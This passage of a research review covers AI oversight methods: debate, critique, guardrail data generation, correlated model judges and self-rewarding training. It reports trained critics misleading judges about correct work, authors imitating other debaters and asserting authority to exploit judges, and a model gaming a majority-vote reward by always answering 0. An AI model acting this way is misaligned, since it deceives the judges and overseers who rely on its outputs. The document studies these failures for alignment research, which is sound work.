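| Always taking the stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. However, the last row shows that a judge who ignored the discussion and always took the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly better on average. Developers would need to know which model was stronger, which they could learn from a test with an answer key. The discussion beat this rule only with GLM and Kimi, by 2.7 points.

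The judge also had almost no effect on the result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. When both models settled on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge nearly always accepted it. The paper assumes that the models honestly look for the truth, so the method has no check against two models that share a bias or aim for the same false label.

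Jiang and colleagues found that stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution, which is consistent with the condition that a judge must be able to check a critique. When a judge can't, the collaborative method, disagreement resolution, often gives better labels, but by letting the stronger models decide.

### Building a dataset: BARRED

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses arguments before a panel to produce a complete training set for a guardrail. Mazza and Levi both work at Plurai, the company behind the system. A guardrail is a small classifier that reads each conversation or output of another model and flags policy violations. For example, a company might require its chatbot to respond with a set message when a customer has sent the same message three times. No labelled data exists for such a rule, so BARRED starts from a description of the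 task and a few unlabelled examples.

1. A model lists the dimensions along which cases can vary, such as how a customer rephrases a message, and then many specific values for each.
2. The system draws a dimension, a value and a target label at random. A generator writes a borderline case that should have this label, with reasons.
3. An advocate argues for the target label and never changes its position. Two judges assess the case and the arguments for up to two rounds.
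4. If both judges agree with the target label, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise the generator rewrites the case to meet their objections and the process repeats, up to a limit.

GPT-5-mini filled every role, and each task had 1,000 examples. Mazza and Levi call the procedure asymmetric debate, but it is closer to consultancy with two judges who read each other's reasons, because no participant is assigned to argue for the opposite label.

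One of their examples shows both a benefit and a drawback of the check. The target label was "no violation". A customer asked whether adding more selections to a combined bet increases the payout, whether it decreases the payout, and then whether removing selections lowers it. In each round, one judge counted these as a single repeated question and the other did not, and the judges swapped positions between rounds. The generator then dropped the second question and added one about cashing out early. This made the label more reliable, but it also made the case easier, because only two similar questions remain and the rule requires three. Rewriting cases until the judges agree will tend to remove the borderline cases the process was meant to produce.

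The next table gives accuracy on test sets that people had labelled or checked.

| Model | Repeated messages | Privacy | Plan checking | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on BARRED data | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, which generated the data | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

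Training improves the classifiers considerably. On three of the four tasks, the trained model matches GPT-5-mini or is only slightly better, though Mazza and Levi emphasise that their classifiers outperform much bigger models. On repeated messages, the difference of 0.02 amounts to about three conversations out of 158. The practical benefit is a classifier that is about as accurate as its teacher model and costs far less to run.

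Checking the labels raised accuracy on human-labelled cases from 0.58 with unchecked data to 0.85 with the full procedure. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases, accuracy was 0.53, which agrees with Huang's results on unaided self-correction. But Mazza and Levi didn't compare BARRED with a setup that had two judges and no advocate, so the improvement may come from two independent opinions and a second attempt at each case, with the advocate's arguments adding little.

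Policies of this kind suit the method because the judges can compare each case with a written rule. However, the judges can still agree on a reading that the rule's owner never intended. In a health-advice example, one judge first classified a factual explanation of vaccine ingredients as advice, then accepted the view that advice has to recommend something. Only the company or its regulator can say which reading is right, so developers should have them label a sample of cases.

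### An audit before using the labels

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring how much better the critic performs than the judge on the kind of work that needs labels. Suppose the shop's developers have checked 300 reports on coding work and found 200 right and 100 wrong. For each report, they record the critic's verdict and the judge's verdicts before and after reading the critique. The figures in this example are invented.

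| | Right reports accepted (of 200) | Wrong reports accepted (of 100) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 180 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Critic alone | 184 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Judge with the critique | 182 | 26 | 0.83 |

The critic scores 15 points higher than the judge, so the first condition holds. If the critic had scored 0.72, the developers could have stopped there and looked for a better critic. With the critique, the judge accepts about half as many wrong reports and slightly more correct ones.

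To find out whether the judge is checking the critique, the developers should separate the reports where the critic was right from those where it was wrong.

| | Critic right (264 reports) | Critic wrong (36 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors alone | 52 | 18 |
| Judge's errors with the critique | 14 | 30 |

The critique removed 38 label errors where the critic was right and added 12 where it was wrong. The judge avoided only 6 of the critic's 36 mistakes and made 14 of its own. The labels are much better than before, but the critic's own verdicts would have been more accurate. The judge is worth keeping only if it can catch a critic that is trying to mislead it.

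The developers can test that. They take 50 correct reports that the judge accepts and have a model write a persuasive but false critique of each, claiming, for example, that step 1,900 disables a test. A judge that checks the cited steps will still accept nearly all of the reports. If it rejects 30, it is believing critiques without checking them. The developers should then change the judge or its prompt, or give it a tool that reruns the test, and repeat the whole audit on reports they haven't used before. They also need to repeat it during training, because the policy may learn to exploit what this critic overlooks.

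## Training models to debate each other

A debate's verdict can also serve as a reward. The answering model and the criticising model then both change in response to the judge, so a judge that judged them well at the start may judge them badly later. Elasky and colleagues left training out of their study, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) designed debate for training. *AI safety via debate* points out that once the model is in use, it can give its answer without a debate. Debate training therefore succeeds if the answers get better.

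### What a limited judge could settle

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, the debaters take turns making short statements, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training a model to win also trains it to be honest.

"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show which problems debate could help a judge solve. It replaces the judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, so its number of steps can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model gives it a solution to check, it can settle some harder ones. If two perfect debaters argue before it for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class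 of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 7. If she correctly puts 4 in the lower half, she has to put 3 in the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and she has to split that half in the same way. After four halvings she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 15, is prime, and the judge can check that. For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes 200 halvings. The judge still only adds counts and checks whether one number is prime, although counting all those primes is far beyond any existing computer.

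To pick the right half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, so the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) criticises the original framework because the honest side may need an exponential number of steps. In the original paper, Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. In their only experiment, two agents chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a classifier, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters helped by supplying evidence, as in the later experiments with hidden texts.

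### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They added rules that dealt with evasive and ambiguous statements but found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a fatal error somewhere but neither can locate it.

Their simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these statements is false but would have to factor the number to say which. In the prime-counting game, Bob would be stuck in the same way at the first halving.

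Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest proof is so much simpler. They worried more about the physics debates, where honest arguments, too, were long and depended on nearly every step. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. A judge who checks a few steps will usually find them sound whether the conclusion is true or false.

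They conclude that we can trust debate only when an argument is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They also believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert may know an answer from long experience but be unable to justify it in steps a layperson could check.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen's team avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the full argument. For a large software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then always win with a manageable amount of work, but debate no longer removes the need to produce the whole argument.

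### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate designed to stay short without requiring Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

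Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rates each subclaim 90% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his error is only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten further subclaims, his error falls to at most about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself. In the original game, her argument would have stood until Bob found the flaw.

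The protocol is harder on an honest Alice, because Bob can attach a small doubt to every subclaim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, removing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100. When Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, since Bob can still defeat false claims.

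Stable arguments can also produce weak training signals. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the recursion and the largest reward in a round is 1. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. The bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round. The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, so it doesn't help an expert whose knowledge comes from experience.

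The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its abstract, which states that the protocol mitigates obfuscation under certain assumptions. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have since trained language models under the protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

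### Certifying an answer is not learning it

These theorems all concern whether a debate can certify a correct answer. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that training is a separate problem, because the debaters have to learn both the right answers and how the judge rules from the verdicts alone. Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They also expect an AI's advantage over people to lie mainly in what it has learned about the world. If so, theorems about computing power may leave out the main difficulty.

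In one example, a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question, supporting its answer with one of two arguments. The first always leads the judge to the truth, while the second leads the judge to adopt whatever answer the opponent gives. Suppose the proposer starts by giving the wrong answer with the second argument, and the opponent agrees. The judge accepts the answer, so the proposer has no reason to change and stays wrong forever. An opponent that always objected would have exposed the mistake in the first round.

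The usual theoretical objective doesn't rule out the agreeable opponent. Every opponent always loses to a perfect proposer, so all opponents are equally good in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues therefore count a loss against an opponent only when some other reply could have won. This solves the example, but they construct another problem on which debaters that follow the improved objective can still get half the answers wrong, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake. Cooperation, like Jiang and colleagues' disagreement resolution, assumes that both models aim for the truth. Developers use debate partly because they can't be sure of that.

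The judge's errors can also multiply. If cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, then on some problems k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. Learning from noisy labels tolerates errors better, since the learner's error rate can settle at about the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues built these debate problems as worst cases. They rule out any general guarantee that debate training tolerates a fallible judge, but they don't show how well it will work on ordinary questions.

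### Early self-play

In self-play, copies of one model argue both sides of a debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters this way can make a judge more accurate. They trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

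The team used a version of DPO on pairs of speeches for the same side. Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the judge's confidence in the speaker's side, r, to set how strongly the model should prefer speech 0 to speech 1:

$$P(\text{speech 0 preferred}) = \sigma(\gamma r_0 - \gamma r_1)$$

If γ is 5 and the judge's confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target probability is 0.73. If the confidences are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is 0.51, so near-ties have little effect.

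Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such trend. But debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy mostly disappeared when the judge could read two opposing consultants' cases side by side, so the models gained little from answering each other. The developers assigned the sides, so half the speeches defended a wrong answer. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy, and it couldn't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

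### One policy as author and critic

Kenton and colleagues tested that in 2026, using one policy as both author and critic. The author solves a mathematics problem, then the critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. Each reasons privately before writing. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the author's final answer is right. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.

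If six of the judge's eight votes accept the solution, the author earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Suppose the critic writes four different critiques of one solution, and the judge then accepts it 6, 6, 4 and 0 times out of 8. The critic earns 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.5. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm will make the fourth critique more likely and the first two less likely. This teaches the critic to expose an error if the solution is wrong but to mislead the judge if it is right, because the reward is the same in both cases.

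On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. The next table gives the policy's best accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the author's reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6 | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7 | 4 |
| Reference answers | 77.3 | 1 |

Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

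$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This share is less certain than the gain because the upper figure comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

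The critic's effect after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its best. Without one, accuracy fell after reaching 72.6%, and developers would need reference answers to identify that peak. Those who lack such answers would end up with whatever accuracy was left when training finished, so a method that stays near its peak is much more useful to them than the table suggests.

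The transcripts show how the judge failed without a critic. The author learned to add text imitating other participants in the debate and to assert its conclusions with authority. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included such imitation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These habits did not develop with a critic, although the author still took shortcuts.

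Another experiment suggests why exploitation carries over so easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded for correct answers did considerably worse on new ones. The reward earned by the policy trained with the judge fell much less. They suggest that a judge may have the same weakness on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

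To keep training with two players stable, the team used a quarter of the learning rate used in the runs without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the author. These smaller updates might by themselves delay reward hacking. But in another experiment with a weaker judge, adding a rebuttal by the author made training steadier than a critique alone did, even though more of each batch trained the author. Slower learning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

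### Failures and costs

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge gave too much credit to length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, players trained through debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

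The critic's instructions gave little protection because the reward overrode them. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the author. The same effect helped the developers when an author told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy. But an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a goal that a model has acquired through training, and the team did not test whether the reward could override such a goal.

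In the experiment with a weaker judge, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then won many votes by making false claims about the solution that the judge believed. When the author could reply, accuracy nearly returned to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The author's reply gave the judge a reason to recheck the mathematics, though its tone also became aggressive.

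Several simpler remedies failed. Debates with a frozen critic, or with the option of a draw, did no better than training without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking. Asking the author to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

The most informative failure came when the team trained only the critic, using a reward based on the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well, but it improved only slowly when it instead had to bring the judge to the right verdict. It can evidently recognise errors without being able to convince this judge of them, so a better critic alone may not help much.

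Debate training also takes more steps to reach its peak. Because the author and critic share weights, learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but separate models would need twice the memory. Sharing weights may also cause a problem that accuracy scores don't measure, because the model that developers deploy as an author has spent half its training learning to win as a critic, sometimes by misleading a judge.

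### Two experiments with different results

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained models in a similar way and ran into more problems. Their author and critic were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an eight-billion-parameter Llama. In the longer of their two protocols, the author proposes a solution, the critic attacks it, the author replies and the critic speaks last. The author's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracy reached with consultancy and that reached by training on correct answers, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, sometimes after appearing to agree.

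The author could improve while the judge got worse because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between answers to the same question. Suppose the author writes eight solutions, five right and three wrong, and the judge accepts only one of the right ones. The average reward is 1/8, so the accepted solution gets a weight of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Together, the right solutions get +0.375 and the wrong ones −0.375, so training still favours right answers. The signal disappears only when the judge rejects all eight. Wells and colleagues suggest that developers who care only about the author's answers might tolerate some false criticism, but that is risky if the judge is drifting towards rejecting everything.

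The researchers present their results as an illustration. They used one random seed for the main figures and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection in place of training. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a judge scored the results. They then calculated what would happen if each player drew several samples and used the one that did best with the judge. If k is a solution's rank out of N, with the highest score ranked N, the probability of choosing it from n draws is

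$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

Drawing ten times instead of once from 50 solutions raises the chance of using the top-ranked one from 2% to about 18%. The researchers can increase the number of draws, n, separately for the author and the critic to see whether each player's optimisation matters.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and a reply from the solution's author helped further. The reply also helped on visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. In all three areas, optimising the critic made no measurable difference, which is hard to reconcile with Kenton's result that frozen critics didn't help.

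| | Kenton | Wells | Gould |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N selection |
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, formal proofs, visual puzzles |
| Author's accuracy with a critic | Rose, then held | Rose | Usually higher than without one |
| Judge with a critic | Steady if critiques were short | Rejected more correct answers | Harder to exploit on programming and proofs |
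| Benefit of improving the critic | Frozen critics did not help | Not tested | None measurable |

The most likely reason Kenton and Wells disagree is the length of the critiques. Kenton's critic had at most 150 words, while Wells's could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words. Without a length limit, Kenton's critic also overwhelmed the judge. The judge's strength probably matters too. False critiques began to succeed when Kenton's team weakened the judge, and a stronger judge deteriorated more slowly in Wells's experiments.

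Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the tasks differed. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, an honest critic can win only five debates, and the easiest way to win more is to attack correct work. On harder problems, the critic has more real errors to find.

Wells and colleagues attribute their result partly to their protocol, which gives the critic the last word. That can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also speaks last in Kenton's main experiment. Nobody has varied length, judge and difficulty one at a time, so their relative importance is still unknown.

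The disagreement about frozen critics may come from the difference between selecting solutions and training a model. Best-of-N can choose only among solutions the model already produces, while over a long training run an author can learn new ways to get past a critic that never changes. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks a model learns on one question and reuses on others, which is how Kenton's team thinks exploitation spreads. The judge in Gould's study also gave a score without reasoning first, and with 28 questions in the main experiment, the team could have missed a small benefit from a better critic. Generating the debates for one question cost about $500, compared with the $250 that Wells's team estimates for a whole training run of 100 steps with its smaller model.

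### Outside mathematics

Kenton's and Wells's training experiments covered only mathematics. Gould's programming problems and puzzles widen the evidence a little, but a program can check their answers too, and no model was trained on them. On a research plan or an ethical question, a critic can always find something to object to. In mathematics, the critic's quibbles over a problem's wording rarely won a majority of votes. They might succeed much more often in assessing a safety report, where almost any sentence could be more precise.

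As a smaller first step, developers could train an author and a critic on reports about agents' logs, some with planted faults and many with none. They would keep the records of the planted faults out of training and would not use them to decide when to stop. If the judge began to reject honest reports on clean logs, the critic would be winning in the same way as Wells's critic. Even if the judge stayed accurate, the experiment would not show whether debate can restrain a model that has learned to hide its aims, or whether human judges would withstand a trained critic any better than these models did.

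## Filtering the data and repeating the process

Debate, critique and simulation all produce some wrong labels. Developers filter the data before training on it, and then often use the trained model to help produce the next batch. An error that passes the filter can therefore recur in later batches.

### What each filter catches

| Filter | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and programs | Code that fails its tests, a label that contradicts the log, an answer in the wrong format | Anything the rule doesn't mention, such as a misleading summary |
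| Model judge | Unsupported claims, harmful advice, an answer to a different question | Mistakes the judge would make itself |
| Agreement among models | Slips that only one model makes | Mistakes the models share |
| Removal of near-duplicates | One scenario repeated with small changes | Wrong answers, and one plot retold in new words |
| Human spot checks | Mistakes shared by all the models, rules that people read differently | Rare errors outside the sample, faults that reviewers can't recognise |

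Removing near-duplicates keeps one bad answer from appearing many times in the training data, though it doesn't test whether an answer is right. A common method is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Comparing embeddings can also catch paraphrases.

Developers usually combine several filters, starting with those that need the least compute or human time. A second filter helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first.

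Suppose 2,000 of a model's 10,000 answers are wrong, and a judge passes 10% of the wrong ones, leaving 200. If a second judge also passes 10% and its errors are independent of the first judge's, 20 remain. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, all 200 remain.

Most pairs of judges fall between these extremes. If each passes a share $p$ of the wrong answers and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both pass is

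$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. At that correlation, two judges together would leave about 121 wrong answers, much closer to 200 than to 20.

### Judges and their own answers

Developers often use the same model to generate text and to judge it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by themselves, by each other and by people. When two models compared the same two sets of summaries, one written by each, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they can't both have been judging quality alone.

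GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models that became better at it also favoured their own summaries more. The judges' choices also depended on the order of the two summaries. Reversing it changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the team averaged over both orders.

A judge may favour its own bad answer because it wrote it, or because it can't tell that the answer is bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by taking cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replacing it with another model's answer that was also worse. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges favoured the other models' bad answers often enough to account for all but 10.4% of the apparent self-preference.

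In a rerun of Panickssery's experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, and there were fewer than 200 cases per judge and dataset. Some larger models did show real self-preference. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, though on only 58 questions.

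A wrong answer does the same damage in training under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If authorship were the main cause, developers could switch to any equally good judge. If the judge fails because the question is too hard, developers need a better judge or one with different weaknesses.

### Mistakes that models share

Different weaknesses are hard to find. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

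$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

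Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. These correlations come from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the cause.

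*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. According to the paper, a model acting as a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. It also underrates stronger models because it marks down right answers to questions it gets wrong.

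Adding judges doesn't solve this problem. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain about as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would give only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of these errors are debatable.

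Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on 400 general preference pairs and 300 pairs about safety.

| Panel | Effective judges, general pairs | Majority vote correct, general pairs (%) | Majority vote correct, safety pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Three Gemini models | 1.64 | 88.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3 | 68.0 |
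| All six leading models | 1.88 | 90.0 | 67.3 |
| Six leading and five small models | 3.83 | 91.5 | 71.3 |

Using different companies' models made little difference, since the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as among Google's own models. Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent votes. The paper's introduction says the mixture also had the highest majority-vote accuracy, but that holds only for the safety pairs. On the general pairs, three strong judges with similar errors were more accurate than a panel that included five weak ones.

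A majority vote can also do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Repeating the process makes shared errors more serious, because the author and the judge change together. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) popularised a version in which one model does both jobs.

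"Self-Rewarding Language Models" first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a scale of 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model then wrote and graded the next batch. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before any self-rewarding to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two.

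Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off and found little improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that the method mainly helped the model use what it already knew. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which reused the same prompts in every round, both a similar self-judging method and the paper's own method got worse in the third round. New prompts might have helped, but the paper didn't test this.

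One response is to train the judge as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgments. This can make the judgments more consistent, but the new judge misses the same kinds of errors as the old one.

Later methods for mathematics and science replaced scores with agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this should provide a useful signal as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single attempt. But if a model answers "12" 40% of the time and the correct "14" 30% of the time, training will push it towards "12" until it gives no other answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the most common answer takes over in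 this way, whether it is right or wrong.

The model can then learn to earn reward without answering the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. Every attempt earned full reward because they all ended in 0.

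*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding methods collapsed on two sets of mathematics problems. Its remedy is to rephrase each question and use the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. This kept training stable for longer, while adding the rephrased questions to the training set did not. The method would still reward a wrong answer if a misconception led the model to give it for both versions.

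Even a reliable outside check doesn't guarantee that improvement will last. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model learned programming by reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the reward came from a real test of the code and that penalties for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse. The training process must therefore have been unstable. The experiment used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, so the timescale of the collapse may not apply to more carefully controlled training.

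A test with a time limit can also hide a decline. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but only by exceeding the limit. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that such sequences exist and recommends retesting periodically with a larger budget. Developers should also keep earlier versions of the model so they can return to one if a retest shows a decline.

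### Model collapse

Besides wrong verdicts, repeating the process risks a loss of variety. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 concerns a gift that somebody else paid for. If a model learns this rate perfectly and writes 1,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention such a gift (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none do, a model trained only on those requests may never produce one that does.

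Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and errors accumulated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original data in each generation greatly reduced the damage.

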